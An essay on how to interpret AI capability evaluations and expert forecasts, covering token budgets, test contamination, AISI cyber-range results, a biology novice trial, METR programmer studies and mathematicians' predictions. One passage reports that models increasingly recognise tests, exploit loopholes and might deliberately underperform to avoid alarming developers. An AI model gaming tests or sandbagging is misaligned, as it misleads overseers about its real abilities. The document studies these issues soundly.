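The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The gains from larger token budgets varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figures rest on only 12 problems. Extra tokens improved scores little on the software tests because evaluators already allow many tokens there. They barely improved HealthBench scores, even though the usual budget is tiny. A score that stays flat as the budget grows is better evidence of a real limit than a single low score, although a different set-up might still raise it.

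AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how a model's token budget affects its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability (here 80%). On a set of cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the longest ones first. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. In May 2026, according to AISI, the longest task in its set took people 12 hours, so the higher estimate probably depends on extending a fitted curve beyond the longest task.

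A model's performance also depends on its instructions and the software around it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes an attempt to automate small research projects with Claude Opus 4.5. At first the model kept skipping large parts of the work, but better prompts and a program to direct its steps got round this. The biggest remaining problem was poor judgement. The model made bad choices or considered a result good when it wasn't. Having it do the work much more thoroughly often made up for this but did not fix it. As with Nim, a weakness that persists after this kind of help should be taken more seriously than one that doesn't.

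### How a score can be too high

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model earned it by doing the task. Suppose a quarter of a test's questions leaked into the training data with their answers, and the model gets all of those right but only 60% of the others. Its score will be 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 60%, or 70%. Testers can check for leaks by writing new questions of the same difficulty and comparing the scores. Leaks can also create a false trend. If last year's model had never seen the questions and scored 60%, an equally able model that had seen a quarter of them would appear ten points better. This is why it matters that some of the very large software projects Redwood Research discusses had no solutions online for a model to learn.

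Evaluators can also mislead by reporting the best of many attempts as if it were typical. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That is useful only if someone can recognise the success, as a programmer can by running ten versions of some code to find one that works. A patient given ten diagnoses can't tell which is right.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any answer in it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised the model's score by 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. Even the smaller gain overstates what an ordinary user would get, since the user would not know which answer to pick. When the researchers instead scored the no-feedback runs by their first or last answer, results fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench,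 where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Exploiting a loophole makes the score too high. Recognising a test could raise or lower the score, since a model might follow safety rules more carefully than usual, or deliberately do badly on a task where success would alarm its developers. Nobody can tell which of these has happened from the score alone.

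Test tasks are also usually tidier than real work. Redwood Research estimates that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on the tasks of METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities. The UK's technology department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used AI to look for flaws in the government's own software. Their account, *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), warns that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model will find and fix real flaws.

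### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By 2025 the best language models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models would help beginners in a real laboratory, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. From June to August 2025 the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

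The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. Their safety filters were off.

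Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five people without it (6.6%). With so few completions, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more completions, and calculated afterwards that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

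Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks suggested that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Together, the results suggest that AI gave modest help.

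The trial measured what novices achieved with AI, which may be well below what the models could do. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Using AI more might not have helped, though, since heavier users were no more successful at growing cells.

By December 2026 these models were about a year and a half old, and some of the difficulties may have disappeared. For example, the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, but Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology make far fewer such errors. Other difficulties depend less on the model. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. A second trial could measure the change if it kept the tasks, the training and the type of participant the same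 and replaced only the models. Without one, the 2025 result can't show whether AI still gives novices little help or now gives them a lot. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate of the risk from the best models.

### AISI's simulated networks

A published result can go out of date quickly, as AISI's tests of hacking ability show. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that the attack's 32 steps would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed them in 3 of 10 attempts. Nobody was defending the network and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

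Mythos Preview failed on another simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. This caution was justified, because a newer version of the model that AISI tested soon afterwards completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version, but this is weaker evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the small network that spring.

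AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with modern protections and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 runs and its GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, with one further run cut short by a technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt, according to the same report. All three models came out between July and November, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

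Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this network, since a model that succeeded 75% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of such a run. They are weaker evidence about real companies, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small and had no cloud services, real users or accumulated old equipment. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

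AISI nevertheless described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for the network that the models attacked, because they might do better with bigger budgets or human guidance. But AISI meant them to start further outside, and their success from the easier position doesn't show that they could do as well from the harder one. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't show the limit of its abilities either. According to Infobae, AISI says the model might succeed with more time, more computing or a different set-up.

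Infobae reports AISI's warning that, at the current pace of progress, models may surpass new simulations before they are finished. Published results can also be out of date by the time they appear. AISI had earlier estimated that time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a result published six months after the test understates the current horizon by a factor of about 2.4. Hong and colleagues published six months after their trial ended, although capabilities in biology may grow at a different rate. Developers also have unreleased models, so even a recent test of a public model may understate what the best models can do.

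### Why a sample of tasks can mislead

If testers drew 100 tasks at random from a job and a model completed half of them, its success rate over the whole job would probably be within ten percentage points of 50%. Benchmark tasks are not a random sample, though, because they have to be easy to mark, and tasks that are easy to mark are also easier to train a model on.

Suppose 30% of the work in a job is easy to check, and a model succeeds at 90% of that work and 40% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 55%. A test of only the easily checked work would give an estimate of 90%, and adding a thousand more tasks of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise.

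Differences between kinds of task can be much larger than this. In March 2026 Redwood Research estimated that the 50% time horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. It had previously expected a factor of about four. A model that can easily test its own work can keep finding and correcting its mistakes until its budget runs out, so occasional poor decisions do little harm.

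Labels such as "easy" and "hard" are not a reliable guide to which tasks a model will manage. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results on security challenges that the company had sorted into four levels:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better as the challenges supposedly got harder, up to the last level, and the newer one did better on Hard than on Medium. The apparent progress also depends on the level. Success more than quadrupled on Easy challenges and doubled on Medium ones, but did not improve on Elite ones.

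AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. A specialist who tries one favourite problem on each new model therefore has a fair chance of seeing a decline even when AI is improving at most of the specialist's work. Trying several problems from each kind of work, and scoring each kind separately, would make the specialist less likely to mistake a decline on one problem for a broader one.

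### One dated point

A single test gives a model's score on a particular date under particular conditions, which is one point on a trajectory. The conditions need to be reported with the score because they affect any rate of progress later calculated from it. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cybersecurity time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Comparing an older model's score from a small-budget test with a newer model's score from a large-budget test would therefore measure the change in budget as well as the change in AI.

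Test conditions easily get lost when results are retold. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* calls Zero Energy "weakly defended", which was AISI's description of the April network. A reader who took the two for the same network might infer a rate of improvement from 3 successes in 10 in April and 12 in 12 by December, but the results can't be compared that way because they come from different tests.

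GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models were tested on the same network, but their results don't give a rate either, because scores of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds. The Astra models were clearly much better at this task, but the test can't measure how much better. That would require a network on which both old and new models succeed some of the time. AISI plans to test models from other companies on Zero Energy and to correct the set-up error in future versions. New models' scores on the corrected network won't be comparable with the Astra models' scores unless AISI retests the Astra models on it.

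## Research on expert judgement

Psychologists have compared experts' confidence with their accuracy for decades, mostly in fields other than AI, and have often found that detailed knowledge raises confidence much more than accuracy. A chemist who has watched a model plan fifty syntheses knows far more about it than someone who has only seen its benchmark scores, and will probably feel surer about what its successors will do, but the chemist's predictions may not be much more accurate.

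### More detail, more confidence

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students the life story of a fairly ordinary young man in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the man's personality and behaviour, and estimated their chance of being right. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20% on average.

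| After instalment | Correct answers | Average confidence | Answers changed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | – |
| 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | 13.2 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | 11.4 |
| 4 | 27.8% | 52.8% | 8.1 |

By the end, the readers thought they had more than half the answers right, but they actually had just over a quarter right. They also changed fewer answers with each instalment, which suggests that the later instalments mostly made them more confident in opinions they already held.

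*Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973), which researchers usually cite as Slovic and Corrigan, described a similar experiment with horse racing. Eight expert handicappers, who predict races from the horses' records, looked through a list of 88 facts about each horse, such as its recent results and the weight it would carry. They chose the 5 facts they would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40. They then predicted 40 past races, with the names removed, at each of the four levels of information, according to *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter for intelligence analysts from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence.

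*Additional information*, a teaching text on decision-making, reports that the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time when they had five facts, and expected to be right 19% of the time. Each race had ten horses, so they did better than chance and judged their accuracy well. With 40 facts they still picked 17% of the winners, but they expected to be right more than 30% of the time. Three of the eight became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same. In the part of the talk that Big Al (2020) transcribed in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, Slovic says that handicappers who ranked the same race twice were less consistent when they had more facts.

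A distinction from the Center for the Study of Intelligence suggests why the extra facts didn't help. Some information adds detail to what an analyst is already considering, and some corrects an important fact or changes the analyst's idea of which facts matter. Most of what analysts receive is the first kind, which makes a conclusion feel well supported without making it much more likely to be true. For the chemist, a fifty-first failed synthesis adds detail, while news that the failures stop when the model can search a database of reactions might change the whole forecast.

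Detail can make a prediction worse. The dissertation *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* found that people who thought about the details of a game before predicting the winner gave less weight to the information that predicted winners. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better* describes an analysis of 1.9 billion sports bets, in which people who bet on the exact score were worse at predicting whether a team would win, lose or draw than people who bet only on the result. Part of that gap may come from differences between the people who chose each kind of bet, but the researchers found the same pattern in the laboratory.

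In these tasks, however, more information could do little to help. Oskamp's readers did barely better than chance at every stage, so perhaps nobody could have answered his questions from that file. The Center for the Study of Intelligence itself warns against taking the findings at face value, since extra information does sometimes improve a judgement, and contradictory information can lower confidence. Still, the experiments do show that feeling surer after studying a case in depth is poor evidence of having become more accurate.

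### How well experts predict

Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson reviewed research on expert judgement in 1991 and asked how experts can know so much and predict so badly. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary, simple statistical formulas often predicted outcomes better than experts did, and training improved predictions in some fields where experience did not. In some kinds of clinical assessment, for example, graduate students beat novices, but professionals did no better than the graduate students. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at detecting lesions in abnormal lungs.

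Camerer and Johnson thought experts predict poorly partly because they rely on rules in which the meaning of one fact depends on another. For example, someone might reason that a model that passes a hard exam but miscounts the letters in a word must be repeating memorised text. Rules like this make good stories, and because even six facts can be paired in 15 ways, an expert can nearly always find one that fits the case at hand, though it may fail on the next.

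In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons between professional judgement and mechanical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine. The rules did better in 63 comparisons and the professionals in 8, while the other 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein also describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and the model was nearly always more accurate than the clinician. The model always gave the same answer for the same scores, though it contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked.

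Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* is the best-known study of forecasts about world events. According to *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011), some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists volunteered for the study and made about 28,000 predictions. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher, and the expert divided the probability among them. The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same.

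*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, points out that the experts easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so that result doesn't mean that knowledge is useless. It also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock's questions were hard and their answers restricted to plausible outcomes, which helped the random guesser. The experts would have looked better if some questions had included obviously absurd answers. But neither point explains why the experts did no better in their own specialities than outside them, a result that should worry a specialist who forecasts AI from knowledge of one field.

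The experts who did best drew on many kinds of evidence and were comfortable with uncertainty. Tetlock called them foxes, and used "hedgehogs" for experts who applied one big idea to everything. When events surprised them, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% as much as Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by about 19%. At those rates, if a new model's results should raise a forecast from 20% to 60%, a fox would raise it to about 44% and a hedgehog to about 28%.

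Experts sometimes expect too much change rather than too little. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs made this error. Detailed scenarios also inflated experts' estimates. When Tetlock split the possible futures of Quebec into many specific stories, the probabilities that experts gave them added up to 1.58 on average rather than 1, and the foxes' total was 2.09. A vivid, step-by-step account of how AI will take over a profession can therefore make that outcome seem more likely, even to careful people.

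When a technology is improving, "more of the same" could mean either that its capabilities stay at the same level or that they keep improving at the same rate. Tetlock's simple rules projected the recent past forward, so for a technology that has been improving steadily, they would predict more improvement.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting bad intuitions, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying good ones, such as those of firefighters who sense that a building is about to collapse. They wrote their paper to find out where they disagreed and ended up agreeing on most of it. In their view, an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

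1. The environment contains regular patterns, so that available clues really do indicate what will happen.
2. The expert has had enough practice to learn those patterns, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, since infections produce reliable early signs and the nurses see enough cases to learn them. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the signs, including some not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition, since any public clue to a share's future price should already be reflected in its current price.

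Professionals may meet the conditions for expert judgement in one task but not in another, even within the same job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. They give the example of a financial analyst who is good at judging whether a company will sell its products but has no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap. Kahneman is especially interested in professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and very little on long-term ones, because success at short-term judgements makes them overconfident about long-term ones.

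Specialists who test AI are in much the same position. A mathematician who asks a model for 200 proofs can check each one and soon learn which kinds of argument the model gets wrong. This is excellent feedback on the model's present answers, but a forecast about the models of 2029 cannot be checked until 2029, and by then the mathematician may not remember exactly what the forecast was. Even someone who made a two-year forecast every January from 2020 would have seen only five come due by the end of 2026. Developers also changed their methods during those years, so a pattern in the early forecasts may not have held for the later ones.

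Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. Feedback about AI can mislead in milder ways. If a specialist's published trick question leaks into the training data and the next model answers it correctly, the specialist may conclude that AI is improving very fast. Another specialist who stops using chatbots after being disappointed by one in 2024 won't find out whether later ones would also have been disappointing.

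An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that a judgement is accurate. Kahneman once interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and each time he felt strongly that he knew how the person would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were practically worthless, but the feeling persisted. He and Klein argue that confidence often reflects how consistent the information is rather than how good it is. Fifty similar failures by one model are consistent, so they could make a forecaster confident about future models even if they are weak evidence about them.

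### Growth that doubles

People also tend to underestimate the future value of a quantity that grows by a constant percentage. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series of numbers, such as a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked them to estimate a later value without calculating. Each of these numbers is about 2.7 times the one before, so after another five years the index would be around 22,000. Estimates were usually far too low, and it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with things that grow improved the estimates.

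The same mistake appeared early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Correcting Misperceptions of Exponential Coronavirus Growth Increases Support for Social Distancing* (Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast, 2020) reports three studies of Americans in late March 2020, while cases were multiplying. Participants tended to think of the growth as linear, with a similar number of new cases each day. Telling people about the error helped, unlike in Wagenaar and Sagaria's studies. Participants who were told gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and became more willing to support social distancing.

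Some measures of AI have grown exponentially. Suppose that the length of task a system can complete has risen from one hour to two in the past six months. Someone who expects another hour every six months will predict six hours in two years' time. If the length instead keeps doubling every six months, it will reach 32 hours. Both projections fit the same data, but after two years they differ by a factor of about five.

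Knowing about this bias is no reason to assume that growth will stay exponential. COVID-19 cases did not keep doubling, partly because people changed their behaviour. Participants in the experiments had to continue a pattern, but in forecasting AI the harder problem is often judging whether the pattern will continue.

In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (2021), Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues compared experts' forecasts of energy technology costs with fitted trends. For six technologies with both older expert forecasts and historical cost data, they checked what each method would have predicted for 2019 against actual costs. Some of the trends assumed that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. Others assumed that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles, a pattern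 known as Wright's law.

Overall, the ranges forecast from trends contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the trends' middle estimates were closer to it. But both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which a trend fitted to earlier data could not have reflected. The experts could in principle have foreseen some of these changes, but their forecasts were still less accurate than the trends.

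Averaging the forecasts would not have corrected them, because they were all too low. In Tetlock's data, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs because their extreme errors were in different directions and partly cancelled out.

### A trial with programmers

Few experiments have compared experts' beliefs about AI with a measured result. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on open-source projects they had known for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

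The programmers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside economists and AI experts were even further off, having predicted savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few programmers. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The study also covered only people working on large projects they already knew very well, with tools that are now nearly two years old, so it doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general.

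The programmers' misjudgement offers the more general lesson. They were estimating something that had just happened to them, in work they had done for years, rather than forecasting a distant future. They saw how long each task took with AI but never how long the same task would have taken without it, so no amount of daily experience gave them feedback on the difference. Reports by AI companies' staff about their own productivity have the same weakness. This time, too, the experts overestimated AI, whereas people who extend exponential growth by eye usually underestimate future growth.

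METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 of the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

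The two trials are weak evidence that a 19% loss turned into an 18% gain in under a year. Both of the later intervals include no change, and METR considers the new figures an unreliable guide to how AI affected these programmers' work. By late 2025, many programmers were so used to AI that they no longer wanted to do half their work without it, and some refused to join the trial. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant told METR that he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

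Suppose, for example, that AI saves 5% of the time on 70 out of 100 equally long tasks and 60% on the other 30. The average saving is 21.5%. If programmers hold back 15 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining tasks falls to 14.7%, although the AI is exactly as useful as before.

There were other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One programmer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Others let AI agents work on one task while they did something else, so they found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

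METR thinks the new figures probably understate the benefit, and that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than they had a year earlier. This is plausible, but it rests partly on conversations with the programmers, and the first trial showed how wrong such impressions can be. METR is considering giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop people from choosing tasks that suit them. Another option is to assign each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would also reduce this problem but make it even harder to recruit people who like using AI.

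### How far the findings apply to AI

Most of this research concerns patients, horses, elections and energy costs, so its numbers don't apply to AI. For example, Oskamp's results don't show that an AI expert who feels 53% sure has a 28% chance of being right. Tetlock's experts predicted political events, which Kahneman and Klein regard as close to unpredictable over long periods. AI progress may be more predictable, since Ho and colleagues' straight-line forecast of benchmark performance was only slightly off after a year.

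Some AI experts also know what developers plan for the next training runs, whereas Tetlock's experts had no comparable information about elections. The warnings about detail still apply in full to knowledge of one existing model's mistakes. Surveys and forecasting tournaments can show how accurate the various groups have been about AI.

Some experts predict very well. Gardner and Tetlock rank weather forecasters and professional bridge players among the best-calibrated professionals studied, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Both groups make explicit predictions and soon find out whether they were right. Even so, the accuracy of weather forecasts fades within days, and beyond a week they are hardly better than chance.

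A mathematician could get some of the same practice with AI by writing down, before each major release, the probability that the new model will solve each of 40 unpublished problems. With a new model every few months, that would give well over a hundred scored predictions a year. The mathematician would learn a good deal about forecasting the next model, but much less about forecasting models five years away.

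## Specialists who examined a system and predicted its future

Few specialists record dated predictions before each new model comes out, so most of the evidence about how well they predict AI comes from individual cases. In these cases, some specialists expected too little of later systems, some expected too much, and a few were right.

### Translation, theorems and chess

In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel published a survey of machine translation. He had been one of the first people to work on the subject full-time, and he had visited many of the research groups. He concluded that fully automatic translation of high quality was out of reach. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a story about a boy who finds his toy box. A human translator knows that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought that a program would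 need an encyclopaedia of such facts, and that the idea of supplying one was absurd.

His prediction about translation held for several decades, and translation does take knowledge of the world, as he said. But he was wrong about how a machine could get that knowledge. Language models now translate the sentence correctly because they learned facts such as the sizes of pens and boxes from text, without anyone typing them in.

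Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, by contrast, overestimated how quickly AI would progress. Their program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 40 years to come true, and Boston Review describes progress towards the pair's other milestones as largely stalled until the 2010s. They had assumed that a method that worked on easy theorems would extend to hard ones, an error called the first-step fallacy.

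In 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. The programs he had seen played like weak amateurs. He won the bet in 1978 when he beat Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the time, 3½ to 1½.

In 1976 Levy also wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years, and that a computer world champion belonged in science fiction, because chess programs had made so little conceptual progress. He was right about the extra ten years, since no program beat him in a match until 1989, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. His reasoning had worked for 1978 but failed for the end of the century because faster computers and deeper search made chess programs much stronger, even though the ideas behind them changed slowly.

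### Go, radiology and pictures

In October 2015, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in all five of their formal games. Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, judged from those games that AlphaGo was weaker than he was. He expected to beat it 5–0 or 4–1, but lost 4–1 when they played in March 2016.

The October games gave Lee excellent evidence of the program's strength at the time, and he probably read them accurately, but he had almost no evidence of how fast it was improving. DeepMind spent the next five months working on it. The company's ratings later put the version Lee faced almost 600 Elo points above the October one, a gap at which the stronger player should win about 97% of games.

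In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. His view of how fast neural networks were improving at recognising images was reasonable, and they later matched specialists at some narrow reading tasks. But he treated reading images as the whole job, when radiologists also choose which scans to do, compare them with a patient's history and discuss treatment with other doctors. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

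A 2022 bet tested a diagnosis more directly. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. It could draw the objects he asked for but often combined them wrongly. A reader argued that this was a serious flaw because it showed that such systems lacked an internal model of the world. Alexander thought larger models would solve the problem. They agreed on five image descriptions, including a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model could get at least three exactly right, with ten attempts at each.

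Alexander declared victory after only three months, then withdrew the claim when readers disputed his marking. In 2025 a newer OpenAI image generator got all five right, and the critic conceded. The weakness was real but temporary. Its disappearance doesn't show that Alexander was right about size, because OpenAI had also changed the method and built the new generator into a language model.

### Mathematicians and the FrontierMath problems

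Mathematics offers the richest set of recent cases. Many mathematicians tested AI systems and said publicly what they thought, and it is usually possible to tell whether a proof is correct.

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems on which the best models then scored under 2%, and showed some of the problems to prominent mathematicians. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, called them extremely challenging and expected them to resist AI for at least several years. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, said that getting even one right would be well beyond what AI could do at the time. Six weeks later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems in the benchmark.

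This apparent failure of expert judgement was partly due to which questions the experts had seen. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, later explained that Tao's remarks were about the hardest quarter of the problems, whereas the o3 score covered all of them. A model could score 25% without solving any of the hardest problems. Tao's "several years" was wrong within weeks as a forecast for the whole benchmark, but it could still have been right for the problems he had seen.

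### What AI could do in early 2026

In early 2025, Tao said that using AI for mathematics was like working with a very ineffective graduate student. He was more positive in March 2026, at an event recorded in OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026). By then he routinely used AI to search the literature, write code and prove small results that he couldn't be bothered to work out by hand, but he had not found it useful at the deepest level of solving a problem.

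Much of his evidence came from the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI tools had solved perhaps 20 or 30 of them with little human supervision, mostly ones on which almost nobody had published. The tools had not really helped with the problems that mathematicians had worked hard on.

Tao gave more detail in *Terence Tao*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel from the same year. He said that AI had by then helped solve about 50 Erdős problems, but that after a productive month models had stopped solving them unaided. At least three teams had tried leading models on every open problem in the collection, and none had obtained a new solution from AI alone. In systematic trials, the success rate on any given problem was about 1% or 2%.

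He compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres in the dark. They can reach the top of any low wall they happen to find, but they can't climb partway up a high one, hold on and help others up from there. He said that in most papers in the top journals, known methods solve about 80% of the problem and somebody has to invent a technique for the rest. AI was good at trying the known methods, he said, but he had not seen it solve the part where they fail.

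Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, said in the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (2026) that AI was "at least at the moment" not so good at creative leaps. She was one of 11 mathematicians behind First Proof, a test whose problems its organisers had solved but not yet published, so no model could have seen the answers. The news report *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, June 2026) said that the best system solved six of the ten problems in the test's second set. Nature had also reported in 2026 that AI could produce proofs of three or four pages at most. Thang Luong of Google said that hundred-page proofs were beyond its models "right now", but that his team was working towards them and could see improvement.

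### Forecasts about the hardest problems

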